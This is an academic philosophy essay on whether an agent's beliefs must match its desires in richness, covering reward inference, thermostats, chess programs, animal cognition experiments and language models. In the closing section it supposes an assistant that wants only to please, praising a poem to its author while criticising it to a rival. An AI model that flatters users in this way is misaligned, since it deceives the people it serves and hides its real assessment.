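Bennett comes closest to a proportionality condition when he discusses animals that want other animals to believe something. When an animal calls and its companions hide, it may want them to believe there is a predator nearby, or it may only want them to hide. Even if they respond in many different ways, by running, freezing or climbing, the caller may simply have learned that fewer of them get eaten when it calls. Bennett therefore imagines a kind of object called a Quark, which the animals can eat,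 shelter under or use to crack coconuts. If they respond to the call by using Quarks in enough different ways, and those uses don't all serve one further result, an observer can reasonably say that the caller wants the others to believe there is a Quark nearby.

Animals with a single final desire could not pass this test, because everything they did with a Quark would serve that desire. But the test applies only when an observer ascribes a desire to make others believe something. Bennett doesn't require it for the simpler belief that a predator is nearby. The test also requires only enough unrelated uses to rule out a simpler explanation, so animals could pass it even if their other beliefs far outnumbered their desires.

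### Armstrong and Mindermann on goals and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann also prove a general result about the problem that Alice illustrates. They are interested in computer programs that watch what people do and try to infer what they want. Their model describes a person with three mathematical objects:

- A *policy*, π, gives the person's action in every possible situation.
- A *reward function*, *R*, represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a score from −1 to 1.
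- A *planner*, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy. It includes the person's skills, biases and mistakes.

The interpreter knows the person's whole policy π and looks for a planner *p* and a reward function *R* that would produce it, so that *p*(*R*) = π. But any reward function will do, because for every *R* there is a planner that ignores *R* and always produces π. More observation wouldn't help, since the interpreter already knows what the person would do in every situation.

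The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Suppose a man walks to the bakery every morning, even on Mondays, when it is shut. Here are five explanations that fit everything he does:

| Explanation | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Bread | Sensibly, except that he forgets about Mondays |
| Empty goal | Nothing | He would walk to the bakery whatever he wanted |
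| Copied goal | To do exactly what he does | He does what he most wants to do at that moment |
| Reversed copy | Not to do what he does | He does what he least wants to do at that moment |
| Reversed ordinary | To avoid bread | As a sensible but forgetful person would if he wanted the opposite |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the empty goal, the copied goal and its reversal "degenerate", and argue that a preference for simplicity favours them. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. No explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself, because applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. The degenerate explanations are close to this minimum, since each adds only a few lines to the policy. This holds for any programming language that can express those lines briefly.

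The ordinary explanation is longer because it has to specify what the man forgets and when. Real people's mistakes are much more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete explanation of someone's behaviour would have to include many such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples. The part about the reversed ordinary explanation doesn't depend on a conjecture, because adding two minus signs to the ordinary explanation produces the reversed one. The two are almost equally simple, so simplicity can't show whether the man wants bread or wants to avoid it.

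Some people have suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann a further rule that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex, which resembles the proportionality condition. This rule excludes the three degenerate explanations, because each puts nearly all the complexity on one side. But the interpreter can then combine them. For example, the interpreter could say that on weekdays the man wants to do exactly what he does, and that at weekends he wants nothing and walks to the bakery anyway. By changing which days get which explanation, the interpreter can divide the complexity in any proportion. The rule also can't exclude the reversed ordinary explanation without excluding the ordinary one, because a minus sign adds almost no complexity to either side.

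The resemblance to the proportionality condition is only partial, because a planner includes habits, reasoning skills and biases as well as beliefs, and the model doesn't separate them. The man's forgetting about Mondays belongs to the planner, but so would a habit of walking that involved no beliefs. The empty goal is therefore not an example of rich beliefs without desires. If the empty-goal explanation were right, the man would take the same walk whatever he wanted, whereas a belief about where to find bread would lead him to different places depending on whether he wanted some.

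The result also does not show that richer desires would help an interpreter find out what someone believes. With the copied goal, the man's desires are as complex as his whole policy, yet he needs hardly any beliefs beyond recognising his situation. An interpreter who had to ascribe rich desires could just copy them from the man's behaviour.

### Beliefs that fit the evidence

People do often agree about what others want and what mistakes they have made. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. One plausible assumption is that people mostly believe what they have reason to believe. If Alice had seen that Bob's cards were worse than hers, an interpreter could infer that she expected to win, and her call would then show that she wanted the money.

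Lewis's principle of charity includes an assumption of this kind. Some common way of reasoning should lead from the interpreter's evidence to roughly the interpreter's beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly Karl's beliefs. Some common set of basic values should also account for the desires of both in the same way, given their beliefs. Charity therefore explains why the lighthouse keeper's study of the encyclopedia is a reason to ascribe the belief about Lima to her, whatever her desires are.

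In a more recent theory, Williams holds that the correct interpretation is the one that makes best sense of how a person is disposed to act, given that person's evidence. The interpretation must fit means to ends, and it must also give the person good reasons for their beliefs and, as far as possible, for their desires. Pautz (2021), in *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire*, illustrates the theory with Sally, a prehistoric human without language who sees a ripe tomato and picks it. Her action would make sense if she believed a lump of mud was in front of her and wanted to eat mud. But seeing something red and round gives her no reason to believe this, and wanting to eat mud is unreasonable. The better interpretation is that she believes there is a tomato there and wants to eat it.

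Lewis, Williams and Pautz disagree about what counts as evidence. Lewis describes evidence in purely physical terms. Williams appeals to the biological function of perceptual states, such as the function of being caused by something round and red. Pautz thinks conscious experience matters too, and that when something looks red and round to Sally, it is very hard for her not to believe that it is red and round. On all three accounts, someone who wants little but has seen and read a great deal can have rich beliefs.

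Williams asks for a kind of proportion in the strength of desires rather than their complexity. He slightly prefers granary bread to white, and he thinks it would be unreasonable if the difference between these desires were as great as the difference between wanting to sit in a warm room and wanting to be tortured to death. Pautz accepts that Sally's lack of language limits how rich her beliefs can be. He can't describe any possible case in which she would believe that there are at least 1,920,762,973 people on Earth, and giving her more desires wouldn't obviously help.

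Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, goes further and leaves action and desire out of his account of what fixes belief. On his view, the correct interpretation of a person is the one on which that person is best disposed to gain knowledge. He imagines an anthropologist whose companion glances at a snake and says "Yorum". The word could mean any snake, or only a rare poisonous kind that looks much like the harmless ones. If the companion cries out and stands still, it probably means the poisonous kind. Siantonas holds that this reaction is only evidence of what the companion already knew, though a critic might conclude that it helps to determine what he believes.

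This reply is compatible with a weak evidential version of the condition. If the anthropologist did not know what the companion could see or had learned about snakes, the companion's actions would be the main evidence of his beliefs, and they would reveal much less if he did not care about being bitten. An observer should be similarly cautious about ascribing beliefs to a stranger who tends a lamp and whose past is unknown. But the stranger's bookshelf might justify ascribing many more beliefs to her without revealing any further desires, so the condition is at best a rule of thumb for when other evidence is lacking.

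### Two Karls with the same evidence

Buchanan and Dogramaci argue in *Representation and Rationality* that evidence can't settle what someone believes, even in combination with behaviour. If evidence alone could settle it, an interpreter would hardly need to consider desires. They criticise the view, which they find in Lewis, Williams and Pautz, that a person's beliefs and desires are whichever ones make that person most rational overall, given their evidence and dispositions to act. Their argument is a dilemma about whether a body of evidence can make more than one set of beliefs rational.

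Suppose first that the same evidence can make more than one attitude reasonable. Karl has found a couple of emeralds in a quarry, both green, and could reasonably either expect the next one to be green or keep an open mind. Buchanan and Dogramaci imagine two versions of him, one who expects green and one who doesn't. Each likes green and blue emeralds equally, so both go looking for the next one. If all their other dispositions to act are the same too, the two Karls have the same evidence, desires and behaviour but different beliefs. The view Buchanan and Dogramaci criticise doesn't allow this.

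A defender of the view could deny that the two Karls would have all the same dispositions. Suppose the emerald must be green or blue, and the first Karl has a credence of 0.9 that it is green while the second has a credence of 0.6. Both would be equally keen to find it, but they would value a bet on green differently. Suppose each wants a medal and values it equally whatever the emerald's colour. The first will be indifferent between getting the medal if the emerald is green and entering a separate lottery with a nine-in-ten chance of winning the medal. The second will prefer the lottery.

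Buchanan and Dogramaci's more general argument answers this defence. Practical rationality excludes only certain combinations of beliefs and desires, so an interpreter can compensate for a change in Karl's beliefs by changing his desires. If the second Karl valued the medal six times as much when the emerald was green, he would, like the first Karl, be indifferent between the two offers. As with Savage's assumption about prizes, the interpreter can infer Karl's beliefs from his bets only if the interpreter can exclude such desires.

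Lewis could reply, as he did near the end of his paper, that a proof that two quite different interpretations could satisfy all the principles perfectly would only prove that philosophers hadn't yet found all the principles. The proportionality condition, which a supporter might propose as the missing principle, can't determine which set of beliefs is Karl's in the first version of the example. The two Karls there have the same desires and have beliefs about the same subjects, differing only in how confident they are, so the condition treats them alike.

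Suppose instead that any body of evidence makes exactly one set of beliefs rational. The interpreter can give Karl those beliefs and then choose whatever desires would make his actions rational too. On this interpretation, Karl will be perfectly rational, or very nearly, which is absurd for any real person. For example, if the man who walks to the bakery on Mondays has read the opening hours many times, this approach implies that he knows the bakery is shut and wants to visit a locked shop once a week.

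Lewis and Williams could reply that some desires are unreasonable in themselves. Both mention Anscombe's example of wanting a saucer of mud for no further reason. Buchanan and Dogramaci think there are few such desires, if any, and that a preference for a colour of emerald is certainly not one of them. Bennett's assumption that desires are fairly constant may be more useful. If the man wants bread on the other six mornings, he probably wants it on Monday as well and has forgotten that the shop is shut. An interpreter who accepts Bennett's assumption can ascribe an ordinary mistake to him without inventing a desire that he has only on Mondays.

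## Simple aims with few or many beliefs: thermostats, chess programs and animals

Real people want too many things to be good stand-ins for the lighthouse keeper. Machines and animals are better test cases because an observer can sometimes say fairly precisely how few aims they have.

John McCarthy (1979), a founder of artificial intelligence research, ascribed beliefs to a very simple machine, a thermostat, in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. It turns the heating on when the room is a degree colder than the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and otherwise does nothing. McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to it: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He also ascribed one goal, that the room should be OK. In his view, it has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heating is on.

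McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe these beliefs to understand one thermostat, and that he defended doing so partly to provoke people. The beliefs are more useful for describing thermostats in general, which measure temperature in different ways but have the same three beliefs. He was even willing to say that a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut still knows the room is too cold, because saying so might help someone repair it.

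McCarthy's thermostat, like Bennett's, meets the proportionality condition, because its three beliefs and one goal are about equally simple. But many things that nobody would call believers also meet it. Dennett imagines saying that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This interpretation gives the lectern one belief and one desire, which match perfectly, but Dennett rejects it because it predicts only what everyone already knew, that the lectern will stay put.

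McCarthy thought the beliefs ascribed to a machine should be as consistent as possible, change sensibly with new information, and lead the machine to do what it believes will achieve its goals. He also preferred to ascribe only as many beliefs as are needed to account for the machine's behaviour and internal changes, which rules out beliefs for stones. But this preference doesn't require the complexity of a machine's beliefs to be proportionate to that of its goals. A machine with one goal might have thousands of internal states that change sensibly with its surroundings, and an observer might need thousands of beliefs to account for them.

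### More senses, same goal

Dennett grants a thermostat, for the sake of argument, about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. He then objects that even this is too generous, since the device has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so the state that an observer describes as "the room is too cold" could just as well mean that the tank is too empty.

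He next imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. Its new tasks include buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping. Each addition makes the mechanism harder to use for anything except heating rooms, so fewer interpretations of its states fit. Eventually only one fits in practice, although others always remain possible in principle. McCarthy similarly notes that a very short coded message may have several solutions, but people almost never find two for a long one.

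What the proportionality condition allows an observer to say about each version depends on which desires count:

| Version | Beliefs an observer might ascribe | If only final desires count | If derived desires count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The room is too cold, too hot or OK | Allowed | Allowed |
| More senses | People are shivering; this is Winnipeg; it is December | Forbidden | Mostly forbidden, because all it can want as a means is the boiler on or off |
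| More senses and more actions | The same, plus which dealer is cheapest and which windows leak | Forbidden | Mostly allowed, because it now also wants a certain dealer's fuel and a certain window sealed |

The thermostat with more senses is a problem for the condition on either count. Suppose it turns on the boiler when it sees shivering, when someone complains of the cold, or when it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. An observer can explain this by saying that the thermostat takes each of these things as a sign of cold. This is like Bennett's animal that gives one alarm call in response to many different signs of a predator. The explanation isn't any worse just because the thermostat can do only one thing about the cold.

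The most elaborate version of the thermostat may have a second final desire, since it buys the cheapest fuel and so seems to want to save money. But it would still have far fewer final desires than beliefs about people, places, dealers and windows. The simple thermostat meets the proportionality condition most easily, but if Dennett is right, its beliefs are the least definite.

Dennett does link belief to desire. He says an observer should ascribe to a system all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. He doesn't usually know the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers in a room, for example, although he could easily find out if it interested him. But this rule only requires relevance, and the improved thermostat can meet that requirement with a single interest, as the bird did with its desire for seeds.

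There may be no exact number of beliefs beyond which the improved thermostat would have too many for its desires. McCarthy probably would not have looked for one, because he held in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that demanding a test for every possible situation needlessly destroys them. A supporter of proportionality could accept this and still apply the condition to extreme cases.

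### The chess program

A chess program is an extreme case. Its only final desire, on the most natural description, is to win or, failing that, to draw. John Tromp has estimated that there are about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions, and a good program can respond appropriately to any of them, but its aim distinguishes only a win, a draw and a loss. Singling out one legal position would take about 150 yes-or-no answers, while one sentence can describe the aim. The program's beliefs also cover 64 squares, each with up to thirteen possible contents, counting the empty square. Its beliefs are therefore richer than its final desire on all four measures, as the keeper's are.

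Unlike the keeper's belief about Peru, the program's beliefs about the board affect what it does. In Dennett's example, a program won't take its opponent's knight because it knows that doing so would eventually cost it a rook. If someone moved a pawn so that the rook was no longer in danger, the program might take the knight. By changing one piece at a time, an observer could work out which features of the position the program takes into account. This is easier because the observer already knows the one thing the program wants, just as the gardener's medal made it easier to discover her credences.

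Someone who has the whole program might still find it useful to ascribe these beliefs to it. McCarthy points out that simulating a program in full can be far too slow, and that programmers often find a fault by first describing it as a false belief. If a chess program kept trying to castle illegally after moving its king, a programmer might suppose that it believed the king had never moved, and then look for where it stored whether the king had moved.

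For anyone willing to ascribe beliefs to the program, this is good evidence that the condition is false when only final desires count. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires without being conscious or intelligent. A philosopher who thinks belief requires consciousness will reject the counterexample, but because the program isn't conscious, not because its desires are too simple.

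A supporter of the condition might reply that the program has many more desires than it seems to have. Dennett says it doesn't want to lose the rook. It may also want to control the centre, protect its king and exchange queens. The program derives some of these desires in the ordinary way, by looking ahead and finding that losing the rook leads to losing the game.

Many chess programs are harder to classify. They can't look ahead to the end of the game, so they stop after some number of moves and score the position with a formula. A traditional formula counts a rook as worth about five pawns. The programmers wrote it knowing that rooks help to win games, but the program never worked that out, so one could say that it wants rooks for their own sake. Even so, a traditional formula has only a modest number of parts, far fewer than the number of positions.

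Other programs learn from practice games to estimate how likely they are to win from any position. Such a program's preferences among positions may be as detailed as its beliefs about them. But these preferences are derived from its beliefs, so they would grow as its beliefs grew, as the gardener's desires about the ferry did. The subgoals are thus either too few to match the beliefs or so dependent on them that requiring a match would not limit which beliefs we can ascribe.

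The opposite reply is that the program's beliefs are poorer than they look. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, considers the worry that a liberal view of belief would have to count chess computers as believers, which many people would find absurd. He answers that a chess computer has "beliefs" only about chess and can draw conclusions from them only about the game. He thinks a category that included both these states and human beliefs would explain very little. His main concern is whether language models are any different.

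Shevlin is right that something is missing, since a chess program that believes its opponent has blundered can't infer that she is tired. But beliefs about one domain can still distinguish an enormous number of things within it. The program is confined to chess because nobody gives it information about anything else, not because it has a single aim.

A chess program might also read its opponent's interviews and travel plans. It might work out that she will arrive late on Thursday, sleep badly and run short of time in a complicated game on Friday, and so choose a complicated opening. Its beliefs would then cover flights, sleep and nerves, and it would combine them freely, though it would still want only to win. Shevlin's reply would not apply to this program, but the proportionality condition would still rule out ascribing these beliefs to it.

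Shevlin also suggests that belief comes in degrees along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states in reasoning and how much feeling it carries. The states of an ordinary chess program do not combine very freely, and giving the program more desires would not help unless it could also reason about more things.

### Sterelny on beliefs without preferences

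Programmers can give a machine whatever aims they like, but evolution shaped both what animals can represent and what they want, so there might be a biological reason for the two to develop together. However, Kim Sterelny argued in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) that the evolutionary pressures that produce belief-like states don't produce equally sophisticated preferences.

Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, sets out the argument before criticising it. The argument begins with what Sterelny called a detection system, which produces one response to one signal. A cockroach, for example, runs away when hairs on its head detect a gust of air. This takes few resources and usually works, since the gust may come from a toad about to strike. But other animals can exploit such systems. Some predators attract fireflies by copying their mating flashes.

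Where simple signals are unreliable, an animal may do better by combining several. A reed warbler deciding whether to throw out an egg that might be a cuckoo's responds to the egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether there has been a cuckoo near the nest. An animal may also benefit from having several possible responses. A vervet monkey that sees a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or just become more alert. Sterelny said that an animal has a "decoupled representation" when it combines many signals and can use the result in many ways. He considered such representations belief-like, because they keep track of the world without having the function of producing any particular behaviour.

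Sterelny thought that wanting differs from believing because an animal's own body does not send it deceptive signals. All the parts of an animal benefit from its survival and reproduction, so evolution should make signals of thirst or hunger clear and reliable. A fixed ranking of drives could then settle most conflicts between them. He asked what an animal would gain from having preferences about drinks if thirst already made it drink. By a preference he meant a representation of a goal in the outside world that an animal can use to work out how to reach that goal. He suspected that only humans, their close relatives and perhaps a few other animals have preferences in this sense, and that even humans have them incompletely.

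If he was right, many animals could have fairly rich beliefs and only a few drives. If drives count as desires, these animals would probably have too few desires to match their beliefs, which would violate the proportionality condition. If drives don't count as desires, the animals would violate even the dependence claim, unless their belief-like states fell short of belief for some other reason.

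### Spurrett's reply

Spurrett accepts most of what Sterelny says about belief but thinks similar pressures act on desire. Signals inside the body can mislead even if no part of the body gains from deceiving another. For example, artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. Body temperature is also hard to track, and the brain has to combine many signals to do it, because the mix of cold and warm receptors varies across the body. The human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, the cheeks and chin have four, and the lips have almost no cold receptors.

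Even perfect signals would often leave an animal with a difficult choice. A dehydrated animal can drink, but it can also eat, because almost all food contains water. One waterhole may be close but dangerous, and another safe but a long walk away. Being slightly hungry every day is much less harmful than being eaten once. A fixed ranking of drives will sometimes handle such choices badly. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) argues that preferences evolved to handle them better. He uses "preference" to mean a state that represents how valuable an action or outcome would be. Such a state doesn't have to be conscious, and he thinks some insects plausibly have preferences.

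Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a desire. Sterelny looks for representations of goals and finds few, while Spurrett looks for comparisons of value and finds many. An observer who used Spurrett's definition would ascribe richer desires to the same animals, which would then be more likely to meet the proportionality condition.

Spurrett also thinks that preferences could have evolved before beliefs. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, he takes his main example from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and keeps a running estimate of the expected reward. When the actual reward differs from the estimate, the program adjusts its future choices. Model-free versions do this without a separate model of how the world works, so they rank actions without having anything much like a belief. Sea slugs can also learn by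 reinforcement, although nobody has found them using stored information about things they can't currently sense.

Spurrett also cautions that researchers who call a program "model-free" can overlook how much information they have already given it. This applies to chess too, where a model-free program that learns to play usually receives the complete position at every turn and never has to tell a bishop from a pawn by looking. Spurrett concludes only that preferences could have evolved before beliefs. He finds it incredible that beliefs evolved first, in creatures with no way of ranking their options.

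This gives the dependence claim some support from biology, because representing the world uses resources and would not be worth them if it never affected what an animal did. It supports proportionality much less. Spurrett's sea slugs easily meet the one-way condition, since they have preferences and few or no beliefs, but he doesn't argue that an animal needs more preferences for every new thing it can represent.

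Papineau (2004) suggests in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition* that a representation is belief-like if it leads to different behaviour when combined with different motives. For example, an animal that sees a fruit tree may lie in its shade when hot and climb it when hungry. On this definition, an animal with only one motive would have no belief-like states, so neither would the chess program. But two motives would be enough to make a very large number of representations belief-like, as long as each representation could serve both motives.

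The frog shows that having several motives isn't enough for ascribing belief. It catches flies, avoids obstacles and escapes from looming threats, but Papineau reports that each ability uses different visual information, and that brain lesions can remove one and leave the others. The visual information the frog uses for one aim is not available for the others.

Papineau thinks humans want a wider range of things than other animals because they can represent a wider range of things. Many birds and mammals learn to value whatever regularly comes before a reward. If an animal always passes a landmark on its way to food, it comes to value passing the landmark, and for a while it will learn new behaviour just to get there. Such an animal can therefore come to want anything it can recognise.

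On this account, beliefs and desires often grow rich together, but an animal has to represent a landmark before it can want to reach it, though it can represent one it has no desire to reach. Language may also make both beliefs and desires more specific. Dennett asks how anyone could ascribe to a creature without language a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. He thinks having to put things into words also makes people's beliefs more precise. If so, language may explain why human beliefs and desires usually match in complexity, and it would be risky to expect the same match in a creature without language or in a machine.

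### Rats and food they no longer want

An animal that presses a lever for food may want the food and know that pressing brings it, or it may just press out of habit. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to tell these apart, which psychologists call outcome devaluation. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, such as sugar, and gave them another kind regardless of whether they pressed. Then, with the lever out of reach, they let the rats eat one of the two foods and injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill, repeating this until the rats refused that food.

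Finally they returned the lever but provided no food, so the rats could not learn anything new about what pressing produced. The rats that had come to dislike the lever's food pressed less than the rats that had come to dislike the free food. All the rats had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The natural explanation is that the rats that pressed less remembered which food the lever produced and no longer wanted it.

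This is evidence that a belief and a desire can change separately, since the illness changed what the rats wanted but not their information about the lever. It also suggests that ascribing a single desire for food to the rats would be too crude, because they distinguished between two foods that would both have satisfied their hunger.

With practice, an action can stop depending on whether the animal still wants its result. In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had earned 100 sugar pellets pressed less after the pellets had made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 went on pressing at about the normal rate, although they too refused to eat the pellets. Their pressing had apparently become a habit, so it was no longer evidence that they knew what the lever produced, though they may still have known. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla later found, however, that rats trained on two actions with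 two different rewards remained sensitive to devaluation even after long training, and in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people by extra training.

Bernard Balleine showed in 1992 that rats also have to learn how much they want a food at a given level of hunger. Rats that had learned to press a lever while hungry pressed nearly as much when they were full, unless they had already eaten the pellets on a full stomach. So their current need did not directly set the value they placed on the food. This is hard to explain with a simple theory of drives and fits better with Spurrett's view that animals keep track of values.

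Sterelny thought that learned associations, together with a fairly detailed set of drives, could explain Dickinson's results without reasoning about means and ends. Papineau agrees, but points out that the rats would still be doing something sophisticated. A rat that merely associates a bell with pressing a lever will press whenever the bell rings, but one that has also learned that pressing produces food will press only when it wants the food. The second rat could also learn to respond to the same bell by pulling a chain when it is thirsty. Its representation of the bell would be belief-like by Papineau's definition.

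The rats' knowledge of causes can become more complex while what they want stays the same. Papineau describes another of Dickinson's experiments, in which rats stopped pressing the lever if food arrived just as often when they did not press. But if a brief flash came before each free delivery, the rats learned to press, apparently treating the flash and the lever as two separate causes of food. They wanted the same food in both cases. However, Papineau doubts that this information is fully belief-like. It may be only a tendency to press the lever when hungry, which the rats could not use for anything else.

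### Jays that store food for later

Western scrub-jays hide food and come back for it later. In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues used this habit to test whether the birds plan for needs they don't yet have. Eight jays alternated mornings between a room where they got breakfast and one where they didn't. In the evenings they ate powdered pine nuts, which they could not hide. After the jays had spent three mornings in each room, the researchers unexpectedly gave them whole nuts in the evening, along with places to hide them in both rooms. The jays hid about three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast. In another experiment, the jays always got peanuts for breakfast in one room and dog kibble in the other, and they tended to hide each food in the room where they didn't get it for breakfast.

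In the same year, Sérgio Correia, Dickinson and Nicola Clayton tested whether the jays were just acting on their present interest in food. They used the fact that jays, like people, tire of a food after eating a lot of it. The birds ate their fill of one food and could then hide that food or another. Before they could recover what they had hidden, some ate their fill of the same food again, while the rest ate their fill of the other one. On the first trial, both groups mostly hid the food they had not just eaten. From the second trial onwards, the birds that were given the other food before recovery shifted towards hiding the food they were currently tired of, which was the one they would want later.

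On the most ambitious interpretation, a jay that doesn't feel like eating peanuts now wants to hide some today because it believes it will want them tomorrow. Its desire to hide them is derived from a desire it expects to have rather than one it has now. The bird's derived desires would then be much richer than its current appetites, but only because its beliefs about tomorrow are richer too.

Later work has weakened the case for this interpretation. In 2021 Piero Amodio and colleagues tested Eurasian jays to see whether they plan for specific future mornings or simply learn to store food where they have found little of it before. In two experiments the birds did neither, and spread their food roughly evenly over the available places. In 2023 Johanni Brea, Clayton and Wulfram Gerstner published a computer model that includes hunger, a memory for hiding places and simple learning from reward,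 but no ability to imagine the future. It reproduced the results of 28 experiments on food-storing birds, so explaining those results doesn't require anything as sophisticated as planning.

The model must still include a memory of what the bird hid, where and when, and this memory is what makes food-storing birds hardest to reconcile with proportionality. Clark's nutcracker, another member of the crow family, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn in thousands of places, and finds many of them months later under snow. An observer who has repeatedly watched one dig in the right spot has good reason to think it knows where many of its seeds are. If it buries twice as many next year, it may have twice as many places to remember, but it will still want a pine seed from each.

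## What language models want, and whether it matches what they represent

A nutcracker uses its knowledge of where it hid seeds to find food. Language models can answer questions about subjects as different as Peru and tax law, but it is much less obvious what they want, if they want anything. Someone who accepted the proportionality condition and found that a model had rich representations but hardly any desires would have to ascribe few beliefs to it.

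Goldstein and Levinstein describe two main phases in making an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. In the first, developers feed a neural network the beginnings of existing texts, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. After "The cat sat on the", for example, "mat" should get a higher probability than "aardvark". An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but isn't especially good at conversation. In the second phase, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and further training makes highly rated responses more likely. Developers can also give an assistant tools such as a web browser and let it carry out tasks in many steps, which makes it a language agent.

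### What the models represent

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have inner states that represent the world, and whether the models are disposed to act as believers with desires would. They find strong evidence of inner representation but think the evidence about action is inconclusive.

Their main example of representation is a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The training data didn't include the rules or mention a board, but the model learned to give high probabilities to legal moves. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, or about one square per board.

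A probe can find information that the model itself doesn't use. If the model's activity recorded only the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and compute the board from those moves. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activity so that it represented a different board, and the model's predictions changed to fit the new board, even when no legal game could produce it. The model probably doesn't rely on this representation alone, since later research found that it also uses a collection of rules of thumb.

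Researchers have found similar representations in larger models. Probes of Llama 2 recovered where places are and when events happened. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming poem, representations of possible rhymes for the end of a line become active before it starts that line.

Whether any of these representations are beliefs depends on what else belief requires. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposed the four standards that later work on language models has taken up: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The Othello model's representation of the board is accurate, and the model uses it, but the representation can't meet the uniformity standard because the model covers only one domain. Assistants cover far more domains, but Herrmann and Levinstein still consider the evidence that assistants have beliefs inconclusive.

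A representation can meet the standard of use without serving any desire. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* requires only that the system make typical use of the representation in producing output, whether or not that output serves a purpose of the system's own. The Othello model uses its representation of the board, but it is hard to say that the model wants either side to win, because its training never rewarded winning. If this kind of use is enough, a system could have thousands of beliefs and no desires. It would not be enough for many dispositionalists, who, according to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, would have to check whether a language agent's overall dispositions are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

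### Reasons to doubt that they want anything

A language model without tools can act only by producing text. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this limit doesn't rule out beliefs and desires, because a person who could act only by writing would still have both. Some models also control robots. Google's PaLM-E, for instance, could direct a robotic arm to pick a bag of potato chips from among other objects.

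Coding agents provide better evidence of desire. They divide large tasks into smaller ones, write code across many files, run tests and change their plans when something fails. A natural explanation is that an agent wants to satisfy the user's specification and believes that a certain file contains the bug. Goldstein and Levinstein find this competence hard to dismiss but give three reasons for caution.

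The fact that an agent gets its goals from the user's instructions may matter less than it seems, since people often get their aims from others too. A plumber wants to mend a particular tap because a customer has asked her to and because she wants to earn a living. If an assistant has a lasting desire to do what users ask, its desire to fix a bug derives from that desire in the same way. Such an assistant might have only one final desire. It would resemble the lighthouse keeper whose supplier sells oil only to people who can answer a geography question, but because users ask about nearly everything, almost any belief the assistant had could help it get what it wants.

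Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that agents are short-lived. Each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, so an agent doesn't build up beliefs over time as people do. Some assistants now keep memories between sessions, but even without them it is unclear why a desire would have to last, since someone with severe amnesia can want breakfast. When a session ends, the agent loses both what it has learned from the user and the goal the user gave it, but keeps whatever training has put into its weights. The shortness of sessions is therefore no reason to think that an agent's desires are poorer than its beliefs.

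Goldstein and Levinstein think sensitivity to wording is potentially the most serious threat to ascribing beliefs and desires to language models. Murray Shanahan and others have noted that a slight change in a question can make a model behave very differently, and Raphaël Millière has argued that current training produces shallow tendencies of this kind and no real deliberation about norms. An agent that wants something should pursue it by different means in different circumstances. If its apparent aim changes with the phrasing of a request, it may not have that aim at all. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies.

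They first suggest that each session might produce a different agent. An assistant playing chess in one session may have no interest in a poem written in another, but its desire to win still explains its moves. This reply works well when two sessions have different tasks, but less well when two wordings of the same request produce different results, because the observer then has to say that a trivial change of phrasing creates an agent with different desires.

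Their other suggestion is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people because it doesn't always say what it believes. If this is right, its desires are simple and make its beliefs harder to discover, but the difficulty doesn't come from their simplicity. Suppose one assistant wants only to tell the truth and another wants only to please. When the truthful assistant calls a poem bad, it reveals what it thinks of the poem. The other praises the poem to its author and criticises it to the author's rival, which mainly reveals what it thinks each of them wants to hear. Each assistant has a single final desire, and neither desire is obviously more complex than the other. An observer could also find out what the second assistant thinks of the poem by convincing it that a certain user will be pleased only if its verdict matches the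 verdict of competition judges.

### Testing what models prefer

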